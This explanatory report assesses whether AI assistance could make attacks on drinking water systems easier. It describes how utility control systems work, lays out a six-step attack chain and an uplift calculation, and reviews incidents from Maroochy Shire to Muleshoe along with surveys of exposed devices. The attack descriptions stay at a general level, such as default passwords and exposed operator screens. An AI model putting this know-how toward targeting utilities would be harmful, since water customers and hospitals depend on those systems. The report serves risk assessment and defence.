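# Could AI assistance lower the barrier to attacks on drinking water systems?

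## How a water utility is controlled and what an attacker would have to do

A public water system takes water from a river, a lake or the ground, treats it, stores it and pipes it to customers. Most systems depend on computers that switch pumps on and off, open valves and measure water quality. Criminal gangs, political activists, hackers working for foreign governments and at least one former employee have broken into some of these computers. Officials and researchers now ask whether AI models make such attacks easier, and for whom. Current models can explain unfamiliar technology, write software and, as AI agents, take actions on a computer over many steps. But an attacker who breaks into a utility's computers must still get past a good deal of machinery, and usually several people, to harm its customers, so the answer depends on the plants as well as the models.

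Much of the public evidence comes from the United States, which has about 153,000 public drinking water systems, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. About 80 percent of community systems, which supply residents year-round, together serve about 8 percent of the population, and fewer than 1 percent serve more than 100,000 people each. The number of utilities attacked is therefore a poor guide to the number of people affected.

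### From the well to the tap

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates American drinking water, divides water's path to the tap into three stages: source, treatment, and storage with distribution (EPA, 2017). In a small town, the source is usually a well. More than 90 percent of systems serving fewer than 10,000 people use groundwater, according to EPA's *National Occurrence and Causes of Boil Water Advisories in the United States* (2024).

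River water often needs much more treatment than groundwater because it carries more sediment and germs. CDC's *How Water Treatment Works* describes the usual steps: staff add chemicals that make fine dirt clump together, let the clumps settle, filter the water and then disinfect it. They leave a little disinfectant in the water to kill germs in the pipes on the way to the tap.

Pumps then push the treated water into the pipes and into a tank, often a water tower. The tower holds a reserve, and its height keeps up the pressure when the pumps are off. This pressure also protects health by keeping outside water out of the pipes. When it drops, water from the surrounding soil or from customers' own plumbing can seep in, so a utility that loses pressure will often tell people to boil their water even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

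### Controllers, screens and remote access

This work is done by operational technology (OT), the computers and equipment that monitor and control physical things such as pumps and valves. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic unit of OT as a control loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and a motor or valve acts to reduce the difference. In the small town, a sensor reports the water level in the tower. On most days, the controller starts the well pump when the level falls too low and stops it when the tower is full, without anyone stepping in.

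The controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches equipment on and off according to a stored program. Staff use an operator display to monitor tank levels, pumps and alarms and to change the controller's targets. These displays are simple by design, and the civil-engineering site Practical Engineering compares their graphics to those of old video games.

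Remote access came later, for sensible reasons. Sector officials told GAO that in some areas a single operator has to run several small systems spread over a wide territory. Remote access lets that person answer an alarm at night without a long drive, and lets outside contractors maintain the equipment from their own offices. But it also exposes control systems to attackers. Hinchman (2026), testifying for GAO in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, told a congressional subcommittee that control systems once largely separate from the internet and office computers now have links to both. Corman (2026), a researcher who works with water utilities and hospitals, noted in *Research-Driven Resilience*, testimony to the same hearing, that many new systems arrive connected by default, so some of these links exist without anyone having chosen them.

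A utility also has information technology, or IT, the office network that handles email, billing and customer records. Both IT and OT use networked computers, but people manage them differently. Staff can restart an office computer that malfunctions, but a treatment process may not tolerate a restart, and NIST advises planning OT outages days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts perhaps three to five years and gets security updates promptly if the office is well run. Control equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, its updates need careful testing first, and some of it runs software that the vendor no longer supports.

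Old control equipment may lack protections that any office laptop has, which can make an attack easier. But control networks often use specialised software and communication protocols that someone trained on office networks has never encountered. The program in a PLC is also specific to one town's pumps and pipes, so skill at breaking into office networks does not automatically carry over.

### The six steps of an attack

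To harm people through their water, an attacker has to get through a sequence of steps, each of which must succeed. This sequence is the attack chain. It has six broad steps:

1. *Find a reachable system.* Some computer belonging to a water utility has to be open to contact from outside. Industry officials told GAO that some operators think their town too small or too rural to be a target. That is little comfort against an attacker who will take any utility that happens to be reachable.
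2. *Get in.* The attacker gains entry to a computer or device, for instance by deceiving an employee or by misusing a service meant for remote work. A former employee whose access nobody cancelled starts with this step already done.
3. *Reach the control equipment.* An intruder who lands on the office network still has to cross to the OT. Firewalls and other separation between the two networks exist to prevent this.
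4. *Understand the process.* The attacker has to work out what each device does in this particular plant and what its normal state looks like.
5. *Change it.* The attacker alters what the equipment does, as opposed to merely looking at it.
6. *Cause harm that staff do not catch in time.* The change has to affect people or equipment before an operator, an alarm or a test reveals it and someone puts it right.

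The steps are not always separate. An attacker who gets into an exposed device, meaning a control device that can be reached from the public internet, completes the second and third steps at once. Weak security at many small utilities makes this a real possibility. Not every attacker needs all six steps. A gang that wants a ransom can stop once it has locked the billing system, and a group that wants attention may be satisfied with a video of a screen it was not authorized to see.

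The steps also differ in difficulty, probably by a lot. GAO judged that attackers no longer need great skill to break into business IT because attack tools are publicly available. It made no such claim about operating a treatment plant. After intruders got into the controls of small water systems in Texas and posted a video of themselves doing it, Practical Engineering concluded from their haphazard clicking that they knew far more about gaining access than about how water systems work. That is one engineer's reading of one video, and people who click at random can still cause trouble. But it fits the suspicion that many intruders can easily *get in* but struggle to *understand the process*.

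### Why control of a device is not yet harm

Even if an intruder reaches the fifth step and makes a pump operate improperly, several things could still prevent customers from getting sick. Most of them are unrelated to computer security.

The simplest safeguard is that people can take over. Many plants have on-site controls that override the automatic ones, and sector officials told GAO that these could limit the severity of an attack. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026) reported that several Minnesota communities kept water flowing by hand during the lockouts of July 2026. Running a plant manually takes practice, but operators get few chances to do it because switching off the automation for a drill could interrupt the supply to customers.

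Alarms and routine visits shorten the time a fault can last. The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' rule for plants that run unattended part of the time, *Wis. Admin. Code NR 810.21*, lists alarms for power failure, intrusion and chemical feed outside its desired range. It also calls for manual override of every treatment function, a daily visit by an operator and a named person on standby. Some plants also shut down automatically. Oregon Health Authority's *SCADA Alarms for Treatment Plants* (2021) cites a survey of 33 small filtration plants in Washington State, each serving fewer than 3,300 people. Among those whose filters performed close to the best achievable level, 83 percent had some form of automatic shutdown for cloudy water. That figure describes the better-run plants in a small sample, so it can't be generalized to the whole country.

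The equipment also has physical limits. A pump can move only so much water, whatever command its controller sends, and a chemical tank holds only what someone has put into it. Utilities can also fit mechanical devices that relieve excess pressure and have no network connection. Corman compares these devices to circuit breakers and wants utilities to use them much more widely, which suggests that many do not yet have them.

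Water stored in a tower can keep taps running for some hours after a pump stops. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report, credits a tower in its headline with saving the town after the attack. Stored water also tends to soften a sudden change in quality, because water leaving the plant mixes with a larger volume that staff treated earlier.

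Finally, federal rules require every public water system to test for signs of microbial contamination and, if it disinfects, to check that enough disinfectant remains in the pipes. In the most serious situations, the utility must warn the public within 24 hours. Testing is slower than an alarm, so it mainly helps by shortening the time people keep drinking affected water.

Known incidents offer encouraging but limited evidence that these safeguards work. Corman, who is alarmed about the sector in general, told Congress that all but a few of these incidents hit business systems, and that staff stopped most of those that reached OT before serious harm or dealt with them by hand. But American utilities have not had to report cyber incidents to the federal government, and the reporting rules proposed in 2024 would exempt almost 80 percent of them, according to GAO. Many of the known intruders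 also may never have wanted to hurt anyone, so their failure to cause serious harm is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a determined and knowledgeable attacker.

### Six outcomes that reports often mix

News stories and even official documents use "attack on a water system" for events of very different severity, so it helps to distinguish six outcomes.

*Stolen office data* is the least serious outcome for people who drink the water. Criminals who attacked a Texas water district in November 2023 posted evidence suggesting they had stolen more than 33,000 files. The district's phones failed for a while, but water operations reportedly continued unaffected. An attacker can steal office data without access to the control equipment.

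*A defaced screen* means that an intruder has reached a control device and left a message on it. The defacement is less serious than the access it reveals. In Pennsylvania, also in November 2023, a water authority switched off the pumps attached to a compromised PLC and ran them by hand, and officials reported no interruption to the supply.

When *operators are locked out*, staff can no longer monitor or control the plant through its displays. Water may keep flowing because the controllers keep running their stored programs or because staff operate the pumps on site, but the utility then depends on its spare labour and stored water.

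*Lost pressure with a boil-water notice* is the first outcome that most customers would notice. Contamination is usually not the cause of these notices. EPA identified about 4,000 boil-water advisories for 2021, from records that are incomplete by its own account. Eighty percent followed main breaks, repairs or pressure loss, and most of those were precautions while staff took samples. About 6 percent fell in the category that includes microbial contamination and treatment failures. Ordinary computer faults can also lead to a notice. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* (2025) describes how a computer problem at one city's waterworks in July 2025 set off a chain of events that ended in an advisory for three Minneapolis suburbs. A notice after a cyberattack is therefore evidence of disrupted service, but showing that anyone drank contaminated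 water would require separate evidence.

*Damaged equipment* can take longer to fix than the outcomes above. Staff can restore a program from a copy, but a large pump may take months to replace.

*Unsafe water* means tap water that could make people ill. Public advisories roughly indicate how serious a problem is. CDC's *Drinking Water Advisories* distinguishes boil-water notices, which deal with germs, from do-not-drink notices, which usually concern chemicals or toxins that boiling will not remove. Notices not to use the water at all are rare. The 2026 incidents brought pressure loss, flooding and boil-water notices in some places, but officials reported no evidence of compromised drinking water, according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

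The order is approximate. A long loss of pressure could easily do more harm than a brief lapse in water quality, because so much else depends on water. Corman testified that most hospitals can operate for two to four hours without a water supply before they have to close and move their patients.

### What it would mean for AI to lower the barrier

Uplift is how much better, faster or more often an attacker succeeds with AI than without it. The baseline is what the same attacker could do using search engines, manuals, ready-made tools and help from other people. If 2 in 100 beginners could complete a step without AI and 6 in 100 could complete it with AI, the uplift is four percentage points, or a tripling of the success rate. Both descriptions are correct, but the tripling sounds like a larger effect. An AI system that perfectly explains something already in every manual may provide no uplift.

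Uplift on one step also need not carry through to the end of the chain. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every step, so its overall chance of success is the product of six probabilities, each one the chance of passing a step given that the attacker has passed those before it:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

AI assistance increases an attacker's chance of success far more when it helps with the step at which most attempts fail than when it helps elsewhere. In an invented example, an attacker has an 80 percent chance at each of five steps and a 1 percent chance at a sixth, so the overall chance is about 0.0033, or one success in 300 attempts. If AI made the five easier steps certain, the chance would rise about threefold to 1 in 100, and it could go no higher unless the hard step also became easier. If AI instead raised only the hard step from 1 percent to 10 percent, the chance would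 rise tenfold to about 1 in 30. Which step is hardest depends on the attacker. A beginner may never get into the system, while a practised criminal may get in easily but not know what the pumps do.

A barrier can fall in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

Corman's main fear is that if models learn to find and exploit flaws in control equipment quickly, many more actors could disrupt water systems, including individuals and groups who lack the restraint that governments sometimes show. Corman added that Anthropic's early-access programme, meant to give defenders a head start with a model that has strong security skills, included no maker of industrial control systems.

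AI may help skilled attackers work faster. This is mostly what GAO had in mind when it wrote that advances in AI could let attackers work faster and more effectively. GAO gave no measurements, and the source it cited, a 2021 report from a national commission, predates today's models. Speed can still matter a great deal, because staff have less time to notice an intruder who needs an hour instead of a week.

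Attackers may also try more targets. If one attempt in 300 succeeds, someone who tries 30 utilities will most likely fail at all of them, while someone whose software tries 3,000 can expect about ten successes without being any more skilled. This estimate is somewhat too high because it treats each attempt as independent, and in practice a wave of intrusions puts other utilities on guard. But a country with tens of thousands of small utilities still has many targets, and a test that measures only whether AI makes one person more skilled would miss this route.

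## Reported intrusions from 2000 to 2025

Only a handful of attacks on water or sewage controls from 2000 to 2025 have been publicly described in enough detail to learn from, and one of the most famous may not have been an attack. These incidents are the baseline for measuring how much AI helps attackers. AI has no publicly reported role in any of them. AI assistance of the kind this report considers was hardly available before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Since then, an intruder could have asked a chatbot for help without anyone finding out, so the more recent cases are slightly less reliable as a baseline.

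### Maroochy Shire, 2000

Maroochy Shire, a district in Queensland, Australia, had about 120,000 residents and a sewage system with 142 pumping stations. The stations exchanged instructions and alarms with a central computer by radio. In early 2000, pumps began failing to run when they should have, stations lost contact with the central computer, and alarms failed to reach it.

Abrams and Weiss reconstructed the events from court records in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. Vitek Boden had spent about two years supervising the installation of this control system for a contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999 and asked the council for a job, but it turned him down in January. He then drove around the district on at least 46 occasions, using his former employer's equipment to send false commands to the pumping stations. About 800,000 litres of raw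 sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Marine life died, and an environmental official said the stench was unbearable for residents.

Staff noticed the faults quickly but took weeks to recognise them as an attack. The control system was new, and the engineer in charge of the district's water and sewage recalled that it was easier at first to blame installation errors. The contractor reinstalled the software, but the settings kept changing. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the system had kept no log of its traffic, so the engineers had little evidence until they installed a program to record it. On 16 March they concluded that a person was behind the faults. The sewage overflowed ten days later, although the council had by then sent workers to run pumps by hand, a measure that has kept water flowing in several later incidents.

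Police stopped Boden's car on the night of 23 April and found the equipment inside. The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, monitoring, clean-up and security, and the contractor reportedly spent more than A$500,000. The number of faults did not return to normal until October.

Witnesses at the trial testified that the intruder knew this particular system in detail, probably better than the council's own technical staff did. Boden started with the first four steps of the attack chain more or less complete, because he knew where the equipment was, how to reach it and what it did. It is hard to see what a chatbot could have added. An outsider with the same grudge would have had to learn all of this from scratch, and much of the later testing is meant to measure how much AI shortens that learning.

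### Oldsmar, 2021

For two years, Oldsmar was the standard American example of a hacker trying to poison a town, but the account of the incident has since changed.

On 5 February 2021, an employee at the water plant in Oldsmar, a Florida city with about 15,000 water customers, saw the lye setting jump to a dangerous level on the operator display. Plants use small amounts of lye, a caustic chemical, to control acidity. The employee immediately changed the setting back, and water treatment continued as normal. That morning, an employee had reportedly seen someone connect to the system remotely but had thought little of it because colleagues often did so.

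Three days later the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced a cyberattack. He said someone had clearly been trying to harm others (KPBS, 2021). City officials added that the public had never been at risk, since alarms would have caught the change and the water would have taken more than a day to reach anyone. On 11 February, six days after the incident, the federal government supported the account of an attack. *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, stated as fact that "unidentified cyber actors" had gained access, and said that weak passwords and an outdated operating system had likely let them in.

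CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that WaterISAC, which shares threat information across the water industry, suggested in an early analysis that an authorised person might have mistyped while trying to make a small change. The article also traces how the original account spread. The director of CISA cited Oldsmar to Congress in support of a billion-dollar grant programme, and an EPA official referred to it in March 2023 when announcing new security rules for water utilities.

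That same month Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the reported attack, called it a "non-event" at a conference of public administrators. Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) reports his explanation that detectives had learned a consultant could connect to the plant's computers from outside, and assumed an attacker had come in the same way. Braithwaite said the FBI investigated for four months, and its officials came to think that the employee who reported the change had probably caused it by accident.

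The FBI was more cautious than Braithwaite. It commented only after reporters asked about his remarks, and said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident. It did not explain when it had reached this view or why it had not made it public, and the sheriff's office said its case was still open. The FBI had not ruled out an intrusion, and Braithwaite was repeating what others had told him. But after two years of investigation, the agencies involved had not publicly identified a suspect or released any evidence of outside access, so an operator's mistake now looks more likely.

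The first account nevertheless remains in official documents. CISA's current online version of the advisory still opens by stating that unidentified actors broke in, but the same paragraph contains the FBI's incompatible statement. Nothing indicates that the FBI's statement came later, and the list of revisions stops in February 2021. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) on the case, a companion to its study of Maroochy, has "Remote Access Attack" in its title and attributes the event to an adversary.

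Oldsmar therefore doesn't belong among successful outside attacks, though people still count it as one. It does show that an attentive employee can reverse a dangerous setting within moments, no matter who changed it.

### Aliquippa and the CyberAv3ngers, 2023

In late November 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers put an anti-Israel message on control screens at a number of American water utilities. The US government regards the group as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The attackers chose utilities that used programmable logic controllers from an Israeli manufacturer, and their message declared all Israeli-made equipment a target. WaterISAC's *A Deep Dive into the Iranian-Backed CyberAv3ngers* (2025) singles out the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, a Pennsylvania utility that ran its pumps by hand after the attack.

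Getting in seems to have been easy. In CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors*, first published that December, the agencies concluded that the devices were exposed to the internet and still had their default password. The attack was also easy to notice, because the intruders announced it on the screen.

Estimates of the campaign's size differ because sources count different things. *Recent Cyber Attacks on US Infrastructure Underscore Vulnerability of Critical US Systems* (2024), by CTIIC, an office that compiles cyber reporting for the US intelligence agencies, lists 29 attacks by the group between November 2023 and April 2024, excluding ransomware. Most of the victims were water or wastewater systems, and a few of those utilities briefly shut down their systems and switched to manual operation. When CISA and its partners updated their advisory in December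 2024, they instead counted devices, with at least 75 in the United States, including at least 34 belonging to water and wastewater systems.

The update described a more serious campaign than the agencies had reported a year earlier, when they mainly described defaced screens and wrote that they did not know whether the intruders had gained deeper access. The agencies now reported that the intruders had erased the programs that ran the equipment, so that the devices no longer did their jobs, and had made it harder for staff to restore them remotely. The intruders had also prepared separate replacement files for each type of device, so the group knew this brand of controller better than its slogans suggested.

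The attackers did not need to know anything about water, though. A disabled controller causes trouble wherever it is installed, and these controllers are also common in food factories and hospitals. The attackers reached the fifth step of the chain, changing what the equipment does, with hardly any of the fourth, understanding the process. The consequences then depended on the staff, who in the reported cases could run the equipment by hand. The agencies warned that the same access could have allowed more serious harm. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that hackers linked to Iran later targeted American PLCs again.

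### Muleshoe, 2024

In January 2024 a resident of Muleshoe, a town of about 5,000 in the Texas Panhandle, saw the water tower overflowing. Officials soon found that hackers had got into the controls. The town disconnected the affected system, ran its water supply by hand and later replaced the equipment. The city manager said the disinfection system was unaffected and the public had been in no danger.

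The overflow lasted about two hours and wasted tens of thousands of gallons, according to SEJ's *Texas Hack May Be First Disruption Of U.S. Water System By Russia*, an extract from a Washington Post report. KGNC's *Russian Hacking Muleshoe Infrastructure*, a local radio item that relies on the security firm Mandiant, puts it at about 45 minutes. Nobody seems to have reconciled the two figures, and such discrepancies are fairly typical in records of incidents at small utilities.

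Hackers also targeted other nearby towns at the same time. Miller (2024) spoke to officials in two of them for *Small Texas town foiled Russian hacker group that attacked its water systems*. In Hale Center, which has about 2,000 residents, the city manager counted 37,000 attempts in four days to log in through the firewall. That number is less impressive than it sounds, because one automated program can make thousands of attempts. The city unplugged the system and operated it manually, and the attack failed. In Lockney, which has about 1,500 residents, the intruders never reached the water system, and the city manager called the incident a nuisance.

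A group called Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of itself changing settings at Muleshoe and at a second Texas water system. The video, which Practical Engineering analysed, shows the group clicking haphazardly. One of the random changes kept a pump running after the tower was full, which made the tower overflow.

US agencies have since reached a similar view of the group and its allies, based on many more cases. CISA's *Pro-Russia hacktivists conduct opportunistic attacks against US and global critical infrastructure*, which the agencies published in December 2025, covers several groups of politically motivated hackers. The agencies wrote that these hackers attack whatever poorly protected equipment they find and often misunderstand the processes they try to disrupt. They mostly want attention, but they sometimes intend physical damage and have caused some, though they cannot reliably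 predict what a change will do. Most often, operators have temporarily been unable to monitor their process and have had to intervene manually. None of the attacks had injured anyone at the time of writing.

The advisory also describes how the methods spread. One group, Sector16, was made up of novices when it formed in January 2025. It first claimed an intrusion jointly with a more experienced group and later began posting intrusions of its own. The agencies think it likely that such groups teach each other. Beginners in 2025 thus already had access to people willing to teach them, so a fair test of AI assistance has to measure what a model adds to that teaching.

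It is harder to establish who was behind the Muleshoe group. Three months after the overflow, Mandiant found links between Russian military intelligence, the GRU, and the online accounts that publicised the attacks. But KTVZ's *US officials find weak security practices at water plants* reported that the firm could not tell whether government hackers or Russian-speaking criminals had carried out the intrusions. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced an indictment alleging that the GRU had founded, funded and directed the group. It also alleged that the group had more than 100 members at times, including juveniles, and that attacks on drinking water systems in several states had spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons. The one defendant in custody pleaded not guilty. A commentator at Lawfare thought the department was trying hard to make the group look bigger than it was.

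US agencies also gave conflicting accounts of Z-Pentest's ties to the GRU on the same day. The Justice Department treated Z-Pentest as another name for the Muleshoe group, and therefore as controlled by the GRU. In the joint advisory, CISA and the FBI described it as a new group whose founders had left the Muleshoe group because they were unhappy with the GRU's support, and who now worked without it. The difference hardly matters to a utility, but it matters a lot for judging whether these attacks reflect the skills of an intelligence service or of amateurs.

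### Poland, Norway and Canada, 2025

Other countries had similar intrusions in 2025. Poland's Internal Security Agency reported that hackers affiliated with Russia had breached water facilities in at least five places that year. In *Cyber Intel Deep Dive*, an analysis for the security company Dataminr, Slowik (2026) notes that the intruders got far enough to manipulate the systems, but that the agency recorded no disruption.

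In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, on Norway's west coast. About 500 litres a second ran out for four hours before anyone stopped it. The head of the Norwegian police security service publicly blamed pro-Russian hackers that August. Nobody was hurt. The release totalled some 7 million litres, roughly nine times the volume of sewage that escaped in Maroochy, but volume is a poor measure of harm here because the dam released river water.

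In October 2025, Canada's national cybersecurity centre warned that hacktivists had tampered with pressure values at a water facility, degrading service to the community. The centre did not name the facility.

Two summaries of a Bloomberg investigation suggest that these cases are part of a broader pattern. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026) describes volunteers whom Russia coordinates against utilities in 20 NATO countries. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026) lists burst pipes, spoiled food and fires among the results of attacks on water facilities, factories and food companies. Low-skilled attackers have therefore sometimes caused harm, although the drinking water cases have so far been fairly mild.

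### What the intruders knew

At poorly protected utilities, the early steps of the attack chain were already easy without AI. Iranian operatives, Russian-speaking volunteers and a group of novices all managed to *find a reachable system* and *get in*, often through an exposed device that also let them skip the third step. A model that helps beginners with these steps is therefore helping them do something they could already do. It might still let them do it more often, or against better-protected utilities, but the incidents up to 2025 don't show whether it would.

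Outsiders did much worse at *understanding the process*. The clearest contrast is between Boden, who kept a sewage system in disorder for weeks while engineers looked for the fault, and the people in the Muleshoe video, who caused one overflow more or less by luck. Two cases, 24 years apart and on different kinds of system, are weak evidence, but the joint advisory of December 2025 supports the same reading with many more incidents. It also helps with the problem raised earlier, that we learn little about the safeguards from intruders who never wanted to hurt anyone. According to the agencies, some of the intruders in these incidents did want to cause damage and were hindered by their ignorance of the plant.

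Attacks on office networks require different skills and provide little evidence of whether attackers could carry out the later steps. American Water, the largest regulated water company in the United States, found intruders in its computers in October 2024. It took its customer portal offline and paused billing, but said it did not believe that its water and wastewater facilities were affected. The company serves about 14 million people, nearly 3,000 times the population of Muleshoe, where an attack did send water running down the street. Ransomware gangs had attacked the sector well before then, and CISA's *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2021) includes several of their attacks. These gangs can clearly compromise business computers, but it is mostly unknown whether they could purposefully manipulate a treatment plant, because a gang that wants a ransom has little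 reason to try.

The record is also incomplete for the most capable attackers. Slowik is more worried about Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to China, than about any of the hacktivists. Over several years, the group has worked its way into electricity and water utilities and stayed there, for reasons that remain unclear. Such an attacker may well have the knowledge that the hacktivists lack. Because Volt Typhoon has not used its access to disrupt anything, the mild physical effects on record are not evidence of what it could do.

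### How far the reports can be trusted

This record includes only incidents that someone chose to make public. American utilities had no federal duty to report intrusions, so they could keep them private, and small utilities may lack the means to detect them. Slowik cites an industry association's figure that 85 percent of American water utilities employ fewer than three full-time staff. The Muleshoe intrusion became known because water was pouring from a tower beside a park and the attackers posted a video of it. An intruder who looked around for a week and left would probably not be counted. Most failed attempts are also missing, apart from a few such as those at Hale Center and Lockney, so the attackers' success rate can't be calculated.

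Attackers' accounts of their own intrusions are unreliable. CyberAv3ngers claimed several intrusions in Israel that never took place. The pro-Russian groups regularly exaggerate the importance of minor access, and they often name the wrong victim because they check whose equipment it is only after getting in. They also boast of having switched off control screens when, according to CISA and its partners, the operators may have done so themselves as part of their response. Utilities and local officials, by contrast, have an incentive to play down intrusions. In both Oldsmar and Muleshoe, officials quickly said that the public was never in danger, which was probably true both times, but they would have been tempted to say so even if it were not.

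Abrams and Weiss attribute Boden's arrest to a chance traffic stop in one passage and to police surveillance in another. They also say the courts rejected his appeal in March 2002, but the case record at Queensland Judgments shows that the Court of Appeal decided the matter in May 2002 and allowed the appeal in part. It set aside six of the convictions but left the two-year sentence in place, and Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal in 2003. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the main story, which rests on physical evidence and a trial. Hardly any other incident on the list has had comparable scrutiny.

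The first account of an incident can overstate or understate what happened. Oldsmar was first reported as an attempted mass poisoning but was probably a mistake at the keyboard. Early accounts of the CyberAv3ngers campaign described defaced screens, and only later ones reported that control programs had been erased. The correction on Oldsmar took more than two years to reach the public, and the one on CyberAv3ngers took about a year. Poland's agency did not disclose the 2025 breaches until 2026. Many accounts of incidents from 2026 could therefore still be revised, including those in which AI is supposed to have played a part.

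## What inspections, scans and surveys show about small utilities

Many of the intruders described so far got in because a utility had left a control device open to the internet or had barely protected it. It is hard to say how many other utilities are in the same position, because nobody seems to have published results from a representative sample, and inspectors and researchers have looked mostly at larger utilities.

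### Many systems, few customers each

Published counts of American public water systems range from about 143,000 to 156,000. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* puts the number at 152,000. Most of these systems are not what people usually mean by a water utility, so the spread matters little. The legal definition includes campgrounds, schools and petrol stations that have their own wells. About 49,500 are community systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025) gives their sizes from EPA's database. The middle row and the averages in the table below are calculated from its figures.

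| People served by each system | Community systems | People served in total | Average per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 or fewer | about 39,900 (80.6%) | about 24 million (7.3%) | about 600 |
| Between 3,300 and 10,000 | about 5,000 (10%) | about 29 million (9%) | about 5,800 |
| 10,000 or more | about 4,600 (9.2%) | about 272 million (83.7%) | about 60,000 |

Utilities serving up to 10,000 people thus make up about nine tenths of community systems but supply only about one customer in six.

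A system with 600 customers can hardly afford a security specialist. Corman told Congress that regulators keep water rates low enough to make investment in technology difficult, and that 57 percent of operators expect to retire within ten years. According to GAO, utilities also have to divide their money and attention between cybersecurity and legal requirements for clean water. By Corman's count, about 420 community systems, fewer than 1 percent, belong to WaterISAC, the threat-sharing centre, although a utility can be well defended without joining.

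KSL's *Is our water safe?* (2026) describes a Utah state audit that included the case of a city that spent about $360,000 on equipment, software and overtime after an attack in June 2023. In a system serving 600 people, the same cost would be $600 per person, though a plant that small would probably have less to replace.

### What inspectors found

EPA's *Enforcement Alert* (2024) reports that more than 70 percent of the systems EPA had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic federal security requirements. These requirements concern planning. Community systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and write an emergency plan, and the violations included missing sections in these documents. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many utilities were open to attack, because a utility's passwords may be strong or weak whether or not its plan is complete.

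Inspectors also found that some utilities had never changed default passwords, some had a single login for all staff, and some had let former employees keep their access. EPA didn't say how many utilities had these problems, how many it had inspected or how it had chosen them. If it went first to utilities it already suspected, the 70 percent figure is too high for the sector as a whole. The figure also leaves out the four fifths of community systems that are too small to be covered by the planning requirements. Those systems may well be worse defended, but the alert provides no evidence that they are.

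Two years earlier, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2022), the agency's internal watchdog, had reported that 19 percent of water systems, serving 40 million people, had not certified that their assessments and plans were complete. The rest had, yet EPA's inspectors later found most of the systems they visited in violation. Utilities certify their own work, and the two findings together suggest that a certificate is a poor guide to what is in the plan.

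More recently, EPA (2026) announced that it had identified weaknesses at 277 water systems during 2025 and had eliminated 350 vulnerabilities. Some of the weaknesses were in technology that controls treatment. EPA didn't say how many systems it had checked, so the share with weaknesses is unknown.

State evidence is also fairly general. The Utah auditors gathered information from 500 water system contacts and found room for improvement in risk assessments, training and response plans, but KSL's account gives no percentages.

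A much higher figure comes from *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article by Franklin Kramer and two colleagues, which states that about 80 percent of American water systems lack even basic cyber hygiene, meaning routine precautions such as changing default passwords. The figure may be right, but it deserves less weight because the article's source is a senator's press release, not a measurement.

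### A scan that covered only large systems

*Management Implication Report* (Evans, 2024) describes a passive scan by EPA's Inspector General in October 2024 of 1,062 drinking water systems, each serving at least 50,000 people. A passive scan examines what a utility's network shows to the outside world without trying to break in. The scan covered more than 75,000 internet addresses, and a formula scored the problems by severity and frequency.

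The scan found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 systems serving about 26.6 million people. Another 211 systems, serving 82.7 million, had medium or low-risk weaknesses. Together these are 29 percent of the scanned systems, but they serve 57 percent of the 193 million people served by all of them, so the flagged utilities were larger than average. Large utilities have more computers facing the internet, so a scan can find more weaknesses at them even if they are no less careful than small ones.

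Evans warned that attackers who exploited these weaknesses could disrupt service or cause irreparable physical damage, but a passive scan can't establish nearly that much. The scan's scoring categories included email security and general IT hygiene, so a bad score could reflect problems in the office network alone. The scan didn't test whether an attacker could get from that network to the pumps. It also covered only utilities at least five times as large as the largest small utility, so it offers no direct evidence about small utilities, though people often cite it in discussions of them.

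### Counting exposed devices

Exposed devices are more directly relevant because they can give outsiders direct access to the controls. WaterISAC's *Censys Identified Nearly 400 Internet-Exposed HMIs Connected to U.S. Water Facilities* (2025) summarises the best count for water, made by Censys, a company that maps what is connected to the internet. In October 2024, Censys found nearly 400 operator displays at American water facilities that outsiders could reach online. Some required a login and some allowed only viewing, but 40 gave full control to anyone who opened the page.

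Censys gave its findings to EPA so that the agency could help get the problems fixed. SecurityWeek reported that the number of displays open without a login, whether for viewing or for control, fell from more than 300 to fewer than 20 in about seven months, by May 2025. This suggests that even utilities thought to lack the resources for security work will often fix a problem once someone tells them exactly where it is.

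Counts that aren't limited to water show less progress. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counted about 134,000 industrial control systems exposed worldwide in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024, with more than 40,000 of them in the United States. TechRadar reported a higher estimate from another company, Bitsight, whose count rose from 160,000 to 180,000 during 2024. The two companies' totals differ by much more than the growth Censys measured, so the trend in one company's counts is more informative than either total. Exposure can also fall for one type of equipment while it rises overall. The security firm Forescout followed a single family of controllers for longer and found that the number exposed fell by 47 percent, from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026.

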